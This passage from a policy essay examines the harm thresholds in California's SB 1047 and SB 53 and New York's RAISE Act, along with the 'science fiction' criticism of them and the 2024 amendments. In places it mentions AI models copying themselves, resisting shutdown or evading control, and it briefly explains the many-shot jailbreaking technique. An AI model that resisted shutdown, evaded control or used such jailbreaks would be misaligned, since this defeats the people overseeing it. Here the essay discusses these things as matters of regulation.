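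Listing specific harms can also reassure companies worried about liability. At the June hearing, a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting firm feared that his company would be liable if an arsonist used its forecasts to choose a dry day. He acknowledged that his model was too small for the bill to cover. Even with a covered model, the arson would not have involved a CBRN weapon, an attack on a computer system or a model committing the crime by itself, so only the bill's catch-all for comparably grave harms could have applied.

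Calvin said the drafters deliberately reused the term "reasonable care" from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, to remind companies of responsibilities they already had. Lawyers often illustrate reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

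B < P × L

Suppose a round of safety tests costs $5 million and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $1 billion. The tests are worth running if they lower the chance of the disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. Experts could argue about whether the tests lower it that much, and a judge could follow the argument.

This legal argument for concrete thresholds applies mainly to SB 1047, which would have required courts to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Under SB 53, a court is more likely to decide whether a company published its framework, followed it and told the truth about it.

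### A duty written around extinction

Suppose SB 1047 had instead barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of human extinction. A developer would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened and that would be caused by abilities its model may not yet have. It could test for some warning signs, such as whether the model copies itself to other computers or resists being switched off, but no accepted method turns those results into a probability of extinction.

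Governments regulate the risk of very rare accidents in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate that rate because they have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail, and they know how those failures combine. AI developers have no comparable records for the steps that could lead from a released model to extinction.

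Hand's formula shows how hard this would be for a court to apply. US regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, which puts the loss of eight billion lives at about $100 quadrillion. A precaution that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth up to $100 million, and one that lowered it by one in a million would be worth up to $100 billion, more than almost any company could spend. The developer's duty would depend on a probability that no witness could measure, and leading researchers disagree about whether the danger is real.

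A court applying an extinction standard also couldn't wait for the harm to occur, so it could only order a release blocked in advance, based on competing predictions. SB 1047 allowed such orders too, but the dispute would have been about something experts can examine, such as whether a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

A duty to prevent only extinction would miss nearly every lesser disaster. If a developer's model could help someone make a pathogen capable of killing 100,000 people, or could shut down the national power grid for a month, the developer could accurately tell a court that humanity would survive. Safeguards against those disasters, such as protecting a model's weights from theft and keeping the ability to shut the model down, would also help against some paths to extinction. Even legislators who cared only about extinction would therefore have had good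 reason to set the threshold far lower.

The drafters could instead have prohibited specific warning signs of extinction risk, such as a model's ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown, regardless of how many people it might hurt. A laboratory can test for those abilities, and a court could apply the rule without estimating any probability. SB 53 partly does this by including evading control in its definition of catastrophic risk and requiring reports of certain kinds of deception, but evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only above the harm threshold. The legal argument rules out a duty that names extinction as the outcome, but it doesn't show that casualties and dollars were the only workable alternative.

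A statute with a different purpose from the state AI bills can refer to extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of its annual defence bill, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It directs the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess and plan for such risks and other global catastrophes. The threats they must assess include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and emerging technologies.

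That definition can be short because companies don't have to prove anything under it and judges don't have to impose fines. Officials can write a useful plan for a danger without knowing how likely it is. The act is a precedent for using the word, but it offers little help to someone drafting a duty that carries penalties.

### The numbers nobody explained

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis includes Wiener's detailed reasons for the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but none for the $500 million. Calvin listed the categories of harm in his interview but didn't explain the figure, and Wiener didn't explain it at the June hearing either. In his press release and his interview with Zeff in September 2025, Wiener also didn't explain why SB 53 used $1 billion or why its casualty threshold had fallen from 100 to 50 over the summer.

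Bores came closest to an explanation during the New York Assembly's debate on the RAISE Act. Assemblymember Blumencranz asked about a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers. With the threshold set at 100, that crash would not be a critical harm, but a crash that killed 110 would. Bores answered that existing liability law would deal with either crash, and that the threshold was there to identify the extreme cases developers had to plan for. "We had to draw the line somewhere," he said, and he agreed that any number involves a choice.

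He was admitting that the number was partly arbitrary. If 100 deaths were the point at which families could sue, it would be indefensible to allow a suit over 110 deaths but not over 87. The exact number matters less in a planning duty, because a developer preparing for a model that could bring down an airliner can't know how many people will be on board.

Wiener also used the $500 million figure to show how little SB 1047 covered. At the June hearing, he contrasted the bill with existing tort law, under which people can sue over far smaller harms. The drafters probably wanted numbers high enough to exclude ordinary accidents, but that would explain $300 million or $2 billion equally well.

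Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said nobody had objected directly to her about the definition of critical harm, including its $500 million figure. The Future of Life Institute had objected to that figure in the Senate two months earlier, but it supported the bill and wanted it to cover more. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, complained to Bauer-Kahan's committee about arbitrary thresholds, but it meant the ones that determined which models were covered.

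### A wider coalition

The legal reasons don't fully explain why the drafters left out extinction. A bill's opening findings impose no duties, so the drafters could have mentioned extinction in SB 1047's findings without a court ever having to measure it. They didn't, and Wiener said in August 2024 that existential risk was not the bill's focus. A political motive is plausible, because people who doubt that AI could end humanity may still want someone to check whether it can help make a bioweapon.

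The supporters' arguments fit that explanation. Economic Security California Action's letter to the Senate committee was about the market power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the price of computing power. Kagan, speaking for the same group in June, described an "extremely narrow category of risks" and gave two examples, the loss of California's electric grid and another global pandemic. Bengio had signed the extinction statement, but when he endorsed the bill he referred to "meaningful risks to democracies and public safety".

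In April 2024, the committee listed 41 supporters, including the three co-sponsors. Many were AI safety research groups or AI startups, but the list also included a district council of ironworkers. By August, Calvin could also name the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and the software company Notion as supporters.

None of these statements shows that the drafters chose the thresholds to win such allies. Some groups may have joined for other parts of the bill, such as its public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The drafters themselves cited the executive order and the companies' promises as reasons, but the aim of building a wider coalition is inferred.

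New York's sponsors also based their case on specific dangers. In July 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming significant. Gounardes and Bores (2025) replied in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* that he was right and that the time to regulate was now. A release from the New York State Senate described the RAISE Act as protection against automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm. It also quoted a warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI", a danger that the June 2025 version of the act didn't list as a separate route to harm.

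### Extinction in the legislative record

The drafters left extinction out of SB 1047's text, but they and the committee staff raised it in the legislative record. The Center for AI Safety quoted its own extinction statement in its letter of support to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In their analysis for the April 2024 hearing, the committee's staff argued that existential risks made the need for regulation "especially urgent."

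The staff also reminded senators that the legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018, through Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 by Kevin Kiley, then a Republican member of the Assembly. The resolution put California on a list of endorsers that included Demis Hassabis and Stephen Hawking. In their summary of the principles, the staff added emphasis only to the words about catastrophic or existential risks. A concurrent resolution is a nonbinding statement of the legislature's opinion, and the staff described the principles as aspirational. Still, legislators had endorsed the language about these risks more than five years before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

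The Assembly committee's analysis two months later opens with a warning of extinction, quoted from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that current and former employees of AI companies had published that month. The letter lists dangers that run from deeper inequality to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". It also criticises the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about these risks, and the committee's staff presented SB 1047 as a way to strengthen those obligations.

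California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, a lawyer could have cited these passages to argue that the bill's catch-all covered threats to humanity's survival. They lost most of their legal value when he vetoed it, because a court interpreting SB 53 would look first to SB 53's own history.

They remain good evidence of what legislators had in front of them when they voted. Senators read about extinction in the same document that set out the $500 million threshold. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had told the committee that SB 1047 dealt in "speculative fiction" with no basis in reality. The staff defended the bill by replying that leading researchers and the heads of the AI companies had publicly said otherwise, and they quoted the extinction statement as proof.

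## The charge that the bills legislated science fiction

Chamber of Progress made its "speculative fiction" complaint in the spring of 2024. That summer, as SB 1047 moved through the California Assembly, investors, computer scientists and members of Congress attacked the bill in similar terms. Only some of them said "science fiction", and those who did meant different things by it.

### Who used the phrase

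Midha (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called the safety concerns behind such bills "largely science fiction and theoretical" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published in June. He thought it highly unlikely that a model would go rogue and build weapons of mass destruction, or turn into Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. He accepted that AI might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. But he said their methods, such as phishing emails and deepfakes, were the same as before, and he wanted the government to pursue the attackers.

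"It almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this," AI researcher Kenneth Stanley said of SB 1047 in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. His remark was about the bill's existence. He clearly disliked its subject, but he didn't say that an AI-assisted bioweapon was fiction. He also asked for a narrower bill about specific near-term harms.

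After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who once led the Google Brain research team, complained that people had promoted laws like it with "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence" (*A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, 2024). None of the routes to harm named in the bill requires superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

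The technology site Ars Technica made the charge in a July headline. Its article, which Slashdot's *From Sci-Fi To State Law* excerpted and Creative Collaboration's *From sci-fi to state law* (2024) reposted, called the idea of an AI system acting without a user's request straight out of science fiction and put the joke "hello, Skynet?" beside the bill's reference to CBRN weapons. The joke doesn't fit, because that part of the bill covers a human terrorist who gets help from a chatbot. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin it had made without any AI.

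Other prominent opponents used different words. VentureBeat reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote about open-source software, university research, bias and deepfakes. The California Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to vague definitions and to holding developers liable for what other people do with a model (CalChamber, 2024).

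### The Lofgren and Wiener letters

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses.

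Lofgren also disputed the harms the bill did name. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons, and cited a 2024 paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. That paper found too little research to say how much open models add to the danger from existing tools such as web search. This finding supports her claim about the evidence, but it doesn't show that the danger was small.

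Much of the letter was about practical effects. The bill required companies to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, but Lofgren said this guidance didn't exist yet. She warned that liability and shutdown requirements would stop companies from releasing open models. She cited a federal report from July that advised against restricting such models for now but recommended that the government watch for new risks. She supported the bill's public computing cluster and whistleblower protections, but she urged the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

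Wiener replied on August 11, complaining that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about *Terminator* scenarios. He said those risks weren't the bill's focus, whatever the merits of that debate. He was concerned with new pathogens and with cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and he called such harms "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)".

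As evidence, Wiener cited press reports in which national security experts found that models were getting close to being dangerously skilled with biological weapons. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Wiener added that OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST had all identified help with such weapons as a risk.

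He answered that California was already dealing with present harms in other bills. He explained that Congress often combines related proposals into one large package, while California's legislature considers them one at a time. He listed nine pending bills on matters such as sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material, AI-generated child abuse images and automated decision tools. Legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that session, and about 30 were still pending. He noted that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed those bills.

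Wiener also rejected Lofgren's account of how the bill would work. He wrote that NIST had just issued detailed draft guidance, and that a legislature waiting for complete standards would never pass anything. The shutdown duty applied only while a model was in its developer's possession, so it wouldn't reach copies that other people had downloaded. He said companies couldn't escape the law by leaving California, because it covered anyone who did business there.

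Wiener was right about the word "existential". A week-long blackout in California could kill hundreds of people without threatening humanity's survival. But Lofgren had also questioned the evidence for "mass casualties", the bill's own term, and Wiener couldn't answer that by changing the label. His evidence was mostly experts' expectations about models that didn't exist yet.

Lofgren's wording changed over the next eight days, whether or not his letter was the reason. On August 15, she and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom that the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call (2024). Four days later, after the Assembly had amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told its speaker that the bill favoured "speculative misuse" over misuse that was already happening, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography.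 By then the two sides were arguing about evidence, and the letter didn't use the word "existential".

### How much evidence there was

Academic opponents argued more bluntly than Lofgren that the bill lacked evidence. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement, quoted by CalChamber, that called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". A later *Open Letter* with 228 signatories asked Newsom to veto the bill because it wasn't "grounded in evidence". After the veto, Martin Casado of a16z urged lawmakers to base AI policy on evidence instead of "existential angst" (*a16z partner Martin Casado*, 2024).

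Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, replied to Li in August, calling the bill a bare minimum against "foreseeable risks" (Bengio, 2024). Another supporter said in the Santa Monica Daily Press that AI-made bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure "aren't science fiction scenarios".

The two sides disagreed less about the facts of 2024 than this language suggests. No leading supporter claimed that an AI model had already caused mass casualties, and the campaign admitted in its own explainer that existing models lacked the dangerous capabilities. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether to legislate before those capabilities arrived. LeCun thought the bill's supporters were naive about how hard the next steps in AI would be, which is a forecast about the speed of progress that later tests could confirm or refute.

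Writing a threshold of 50 deaths or $500 million in damage into a bill doesn't provide evidence that such harm is likely. But the routes to harm that the bills name describe abilities a laboratory can test for, so they do answer the complaint that nobody could ever check such fears.

In its August 2 letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) took a position that fits poorly with Midha's. The firm called the bill unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or bioweapons, or to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Those laws exist because the government considers such attacks possible. The firm disputed only whether a new law aimed at AI developers would add anything to the laws against attackers.

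A criminal statute mostly applies after an attack, and someone planning to kill thousands of people may not be deterred by a prison sentence. SB 1047 would have put duties on a developer that had no wish to hurt anyone but whose model might give an attacker the expertise they lacked. Whether those duties were worth the burden depends on how much expertise a model adds, so judging the firm's legal argument requires evidence on that question.

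### The sponsors' beliefs

Some opponents of SB 1047 thought its wording hid its purpose. Daniel Jeffries, an AI commentator, told Ars Technica that groups that believe in "the end of the world by sentient machine" had drafted the bill, and that nobody could write a sensible light-touch bill from that premise. An article in Creative Collaboration pointed to Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure would favour AI systems that preserve themselves, and that such systems could eventually displace humans as the dominant species. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology policy writer, said in the same article that "AI doomers" were seeking power through "fictional-led legislation".

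Others focused on the bill's backers and their funding. Reason noted that the Center for AI Safety received funding from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and that wealthy donors had backed the wider AI safety movement. In July, Fortune (2024) described the sponsors' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has a strong interest in existential risk. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things". The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* quoted an opponent who blamed AI regulation on "a handful of delusional think tanks".

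Supporters sometimes gave the same account of the bill's purpose. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the campaign, described SB 1047 as making companies reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". Stanford Law School published an interview with the law professor Mark Lemley under the title *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. The Center for AI Safety had also quoted its extinction statement in its letter to the Senate committee. It's fair to conclude that fear of extinction motivated some of the people behind the bill.

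A sponsor's motive doesn't determine what a law requires. If a campaigner who wants to ban alcohol supports a drink-driving limit as a first step, the police can still enforce only the limit. SB 1047's co-sponsors also had different concerns. One of them, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic policy. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that people could support the bill without finding a killer-AI scenario plausible, because the risks of hacked infrastructure and bioweapons were reason enough.

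Ars Technica looked for the sponsors' fears in the bill's text. The bill referred to conduct that would involve "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human had done it. This wording had an ordinary legal use, since it spared judges from deciding whether software can intend anything, but the article took it as a sign of belief in AI agency that didn't exist. The article also said the bill focused more on autonomous AI than on people using AI to do harm, though two of the bill's three named routes covered human attackers.

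Motives matter more where a law leaves officials room to interpret or extend it. a16z objected that, starting in 2027, a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could change the definition of a covered model with few limits on its discretion. An official who feared extinction might use that power more aggressively than one who didn't. The August amendments removed the division, but the bill kept its catch-all for other grave harms.

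A numerical threshold and a closed list of routes to harm are a good response to this argument because they limit what a zealous official can do. If a model causes $10 million in damage, the attorney general can't classify that as a catastrophic risk because of worries about what might come next. SB 53 is less open to this argument than SB 1047 was because it has no catch-all. But neither bill set an upper limit on harm, so critics were right that the definitions covered extinction.

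### Tests too immature for legal duties

Lofgren argued that the bill would require developers to measure something they didn't yet know how to measure. Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said researchers still disagreed about its basic terms. Similarly, a16z objected that outside auditors would have no standard measures to apply, and that company officers would have to describe the size of possible harms under penalty of perjury.

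Lofgren and Eshoo's August 19 letter cites a 2023 analysis by Stanford researchers that works against the letter's conclusion. The analysis examined "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. It found that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests, and that the improvement looks gradual under other scoring methods. It doesn't show that the abilities are unreal. If dangerous skills develop gradually, a developer has a better chance of detecting one before it becomes serious.

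In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter from the summer of 2024, Ng attacked the $500 million definition. He wrote that a model builder could be liable if someone used its model to do that much damage, and that no builder could make sure this never happened. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for bombs, he argued, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He wanted legislators to regulate applications, such as the blender and the bomb, rather than the motor.

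Ng also had technical reasons. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further to remove its safeguards, and he wrote that there was no known defence against this. Users had also found ways to get harmful answers from closed models. Researchers at Anthropic had just published one such method, many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests until the model follows the pattern.

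The bill didn't require the certainty that Ng described. The version before the Assembly that summer required "reasonable assurance," which it stated didn't mean full certainty. The final text required reasonable care. A developer that tested its model properly and added sensible safeguards could have met that standard even if a determined attacker got past them.

His point about open models is harder to dismiss. Suppose a developer finds that its model can help make a nerve agent, and that its safeguards stop nearly all such requests. Those safeguards may amount to reasonable care if the developer runs the model on its own servers. But if it publishes the weights, anyone with modest skill can remove them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Reasonable care might then mean keeping the weights private, so open-source developers had good reason to worry, even though the bill never banned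 open release.

The motor comparison also fails for a model of this kind. Unlike a motor, which adds nothing to a bomb-maker's knowledge, a sufficiently capable model might contribute the part of a weapons project that the attacker couldn't do alone. The developer can check for that ability before anyone builds an application on the model.

Defining catastrophe by deaths and dollars doesn't answer the objection that the science may not support the required tests. It may make the problem worse, because it is even harder to test whether a model could cause a given dollar amount of damage than whether it has a dangerous ability. Wiener's better replies were that companies had already promised to run such tests and that NIST was drafting guidance for them. SB 53 later weakened the objection by having large developers choose, publish and follow their own tests, so the state no longer requires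 a judgement that the science may not support.

### Discrimination and deepfakes

Li was most alarmed that SB 1047 did nothing about bias and deepfakes. She argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024) that the bill instead set an arbitrary limit on computing power, and would restrict useful research without protecting anyone. Ng likewise told KQED that the bill regulated hypothetical risks of the technology "rather than concrete risks of actual applications".

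This argument is the hardest to answer with a harm threshold, because the threshold itself excludes present harms. Suppose an AI hiring tool unfairly rejects 100,000 women over five years. The tool kills nobody, and even if the women's lost wages exceeded $1 billion, the loss wouldn't count because it didn't happen in any of the ways the bills list. Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50, or even to five, wouldn't help these women.

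The evidence is mixed on whether SB 1047 took attention or effort away from such people. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) counted more than a dozen comprehensive state privacy laws since 2018. It also described a Utah law that requires AI systems to disclose what they are and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. In Time, Ng himself welcomed a US Senate vote that July for a bill on sexual deepfakes, along with new federal guidance on fake product reviews. Legislators were able to work on both kinds of harm in the same year.

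The Carnegie Endowment found that no other state AI measure had produced as much discussion and controversy as SB 1047. Newsom signed at least five of the nine bills on Wiener's list in September 2024, including three on election material. But AB 2930, also on the list, didn't pass. It would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools and came closest to addressing Lofgren's concern about discrimination. Nobody has shown that AB 2930 failed because of SB 1047, and the technology industry had its own objections to AB 2930.

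Laws about applications are not always easier to defend, though Ng's argument implies that they are. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the election deepfake laws on Wiener's list, one because it conflicted with federal protections for online platforms and the other because it violated free speech.

An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (2024) gave the most sensible answer to the crowding-out argument. It welcomed the bills on specific misuse but said they didn't remove the need to prevent future harms. A state can legislate on both. The crowding-out argument would be much stronger if SB 1047 had replaced those bills or taken money from them, but Lofgren and Li didn't show that it had.

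### Claims that reporters and researchers corrected

Some of the opposition to SB 1047 relied on mistakes about what the bill required. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) identified four subjects that opponents had misrepresented: how certain a developer had to be that its model was safe, what counted as perjury, how far the shutdown duty went, and which developers the bill covered.

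The most frightening claim came from a letter that Y Combinator organised, which said developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The newsletter article *Lies and deception* called this flatly untrue, and Wiener called it categorically false. An early version of the bill did require developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means lying under oath, not honestly failing to predict a crime. Even a16z conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, though it feared that prosecutors would second-guess uncertain judgements. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August.

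Li also described the "kill switch" too broadly. She wrote that every model above the threshold would need one, and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could delete. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so a student who had downloaded a model could have kept using it. A startup that used the model through the developer's servers could still have lost access.

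The a16z interview contained a plainer error. The bill's threshold was 10^26 total operations used to train a model, but the interviewer gave it as 10^26 operations per second and claimed that the bill would have treated a Macintosh G4, a home computer from 1999, as a national security threat. Midha called this a great example. A G4 could perform roughly a billion operations per second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold.

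The firm had also got the science wrong in a different debate. In a 2023 letter to President Biden, it claimed that researchers had resolved the "black box" problem (nobody can fully explain how a large AI model arrives at its answers). *Lies and deception* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who said this went massively against the scientific consensus, and reports that Casado later retracted it. These errors weakened the opponents' claim to have science on their side, but they don't affect Lofgren's argument about immature testing.

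### The warnings of 2023

In response to the science fiction charge, supporters said the industry had raised the alarm itself. KQED reported that in March 2023 more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers had warned of profound risks, and that many of those who had raised concerns were now dismissing them as science fiction.

The reply works best against companies. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and that month he also recommended to the US Senate that the government license powerful AI models, which is stricter than what SB 1047 required. His company, OpenAI, opposed the bill in August 2024. Google also opposed it, although the head of Google DeepMind had signed the statement.

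Even so, OpenAI didn't call the danger fictional. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI argued in its letter that the federal government should regulate AI and that companies would leave California if the bill passed. Someone can consistently believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and that a state legislature is the wrong body to prevent it. Still, this position was convenient for OpenAI, since Congress had passed no law to prevent such a catastrophe.

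The people who dismissed the risks were mostly long-standing sceptics. Ng and LeCun had both argued against extinction fears in 2023, and neither signed the statement. KQED doesn't name anyone who first warned of grave risks and then called them science fiction. The reply therefore shows that some companies resisted binding rules on dangers they had publicly described, but it doesn't refute critics who had doubted those dangers all along.

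### From science fiction to a patchwork of state laws

Newsom's veto led to research on the evidence that critics said the bill lacked. Lofgren praised the veto and said that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). According to the California State Senate, Newsom asked his expert working group for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. Wiener drew on the group's report for SB 53, which made it harder for opponents to say that the state had not consulted the science.

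In 2025 the main complaints were about cost, competition with China and conflicting state rules. Industry critics of SB 53 asked for a single national standard and warned that separate state laws would create friction and duplication. Anthropic endorsed the bill but also said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that June, Midha, who had called the concerns behind SB 1047 science fiction a year earlier, complained on X that the act would only hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead.

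The patchwork complaint had been part of the case against SB 1047 from the start. In its August 2024 letter, a16z argued that the bill violated the dormant Commerce Clause, which lets courts strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily. President Trump's December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws partly on the same ground. This objection would apply whether a law was about bioweapons or chatbots for children, so changing a bill's harm threshold cannot answer it.

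The older charge didn't disappear entirely. About two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would favour it over startups. Ng had said something similar about lobbying for SB 1047. But no leading opponent of SB 53 or the RAISE Act seems to have made the science-fiction charge their main argument against either bill.

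The definitions alone don't easily explain that change. SB 53 added loss of control as a separate route to harm, and New York followed in 2026, so the later laws resembled science fiction more than SB 1047 had. But they left out SB 1047's ban on risky releases and its largest penalties. Opponents probably made the "science fiction" charge partly because SB 1047 threatened to cost them a great deal, and had less reason to make it once the duties were lighter.

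A specific number can also be misreported. The Reason Foundation, the think tank that publishes *Reason*, misstated the RAISE Act's threshold of 100 people as 100 million, nearly 30 percent of the US population. The error made the act appear to address the kind of apocalypse its drafters had avoided naming.

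## What advocates gave up to pass a law

Between August 2024 and March 2026, supporters of the three bills gave up a new state agency, two bans on releasing dangerous models, a requirement for outside audits and most of the money at stake in fines. They conceded much less on wording, because SB 1047, the first and most ambitious of the bills, hadn't used the words "extinction" or "existential".

### Whether anyone traded away the word "extinction"

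The history of SB 1047 shows no sign that anyone cut extinction from an early draft to win votes. By March 2024, well before the main round of amendments, the bill already described its hazards as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Wiener's office, in its summary of the August amendments, listed changes to agencies, penalties and legal standards, but none to the description of the danger.

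In September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways in which the drafters had narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. Removing a reference to extinction isn't among them, and no drafter or opponent seems to have described the word's absence as a concession.

The drafters may still have chosen milder words for political reasons before they published anything and the bargaining began, but nobody has documented it. Supporters did prefer comparisons with industrial accidents. In July 2024, Ari Kagan told lawmakers that the bill was needed to prevent an AI disaster akin to Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, according to LAist.

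SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol". The final SB 53 calls the same kind of document a "frontier AI framework", which sounds less like an admission of danger. Other changes in wording made the danger sound slightly more alarming, even though the duties attached to it became much lighter. SB 1047's "critical harm" became "catastrophic risk", and the later laws added loss of control as a separate route to harm.

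### The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047

The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 with amendments on August 15, 2024, and the legislature revised the text on August 19 and 22, according to the bill history on LegiPlex. SC Media reported that Wiener said he had made some of the changes at Anthropic's request. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

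Removing the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency, from the bill had little effect on enforcement, because the bill had always left suing developers to the attorney general. The amended bill gave some of the division's work to California's existing Government Operations Agency and to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, noted in his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047* that the board could issue regulations for auditors, but that developers didn't have to follow its guidance on preventing harm.

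The bill also gave state officials little power to extend its coverage. From 2027 the agency could have changed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the separate requirement that a newly trained model cost more than $100 million in computing power. Mowshowitz expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by then. To cover a dangerous model trained for $40 million, officials would have had to ask the legislature for a new law.

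The amendments also removed the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers would still have had to tell the state that they were complying, but a false statement would have brought a civil penalty instead of a criminal one. Advocates gave up little here, because the perjury penalty would have applied only to people who lied.

The change in the legal standard was more important. The earlier text required "reasonable assurance" that a model didn't pose an unreasonable risk, while the amended text required developers to take "reasonable care". This shifted the test from the result to the developer's conduct. Suppose a company runs every test that a careful developer would run, and the results are ambiguous. It may be unable to give reasonable assurance, but it can more easily argue that it took reasonable care. A court might still find that releasing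 the model on those results was careless.

A court could have judged a developer's care by comparing its safety plan with those of companies that had similar models. This would have helped against a company much worse than its competitors, but less so if the whole industry was careless, as many people who fear extinction believe. The bill made the comparison relevant but not conclusive, so a court could still have found that every company's tests were inadequate.

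Mowshowitz didn't consider the new standard a great loss. Companies already owe reasonable care under the common law, and a company that carelessly caused a disaster would face lawsuits with or without SB 1047. He thought the bill mainly added a published safety plan that outsiders could criticise and a court could later use as evidence.

Mowshowitz was much more worried about the limits on enforcement before harm. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could have sought civil penalties from a developer for breaking its safety duties even if nothing had gone wrong. The amendments limited those penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. If a company trained a huge model with no safety plan and nobody was hurt, the attorney general could have asked a court to order the company to comply or stop, but generally couldn't have fined it. Mowshowitz called this "rather scary in the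 context of potentially catastrophic harms" and "a big compromise".

Fines after the event can deter ordinary carelessness because companies expect to survive to pay them. They deter less as the possible disaster grows, since a company can't lose more than it owns. A firm worth $10 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect the fine. For someone who fears extinction, enforcement before harm is therefore the most valuable part of a safety law. In August 2024, the drafters limited it to court orders and cases of imminent danger.

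Not every amendment weakened the bill. Some would have required developers to publish their safety plans, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, and penalized auditors who misrepresented their findings. The drafters also removed a rule that had little to do with safety, on how cloud companies priced computing power. The changes did not satisfy the bill's fiercest opponents, and Martin Casado of a16z called them "window dressing", SC Media reported.

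### Newsom's veto

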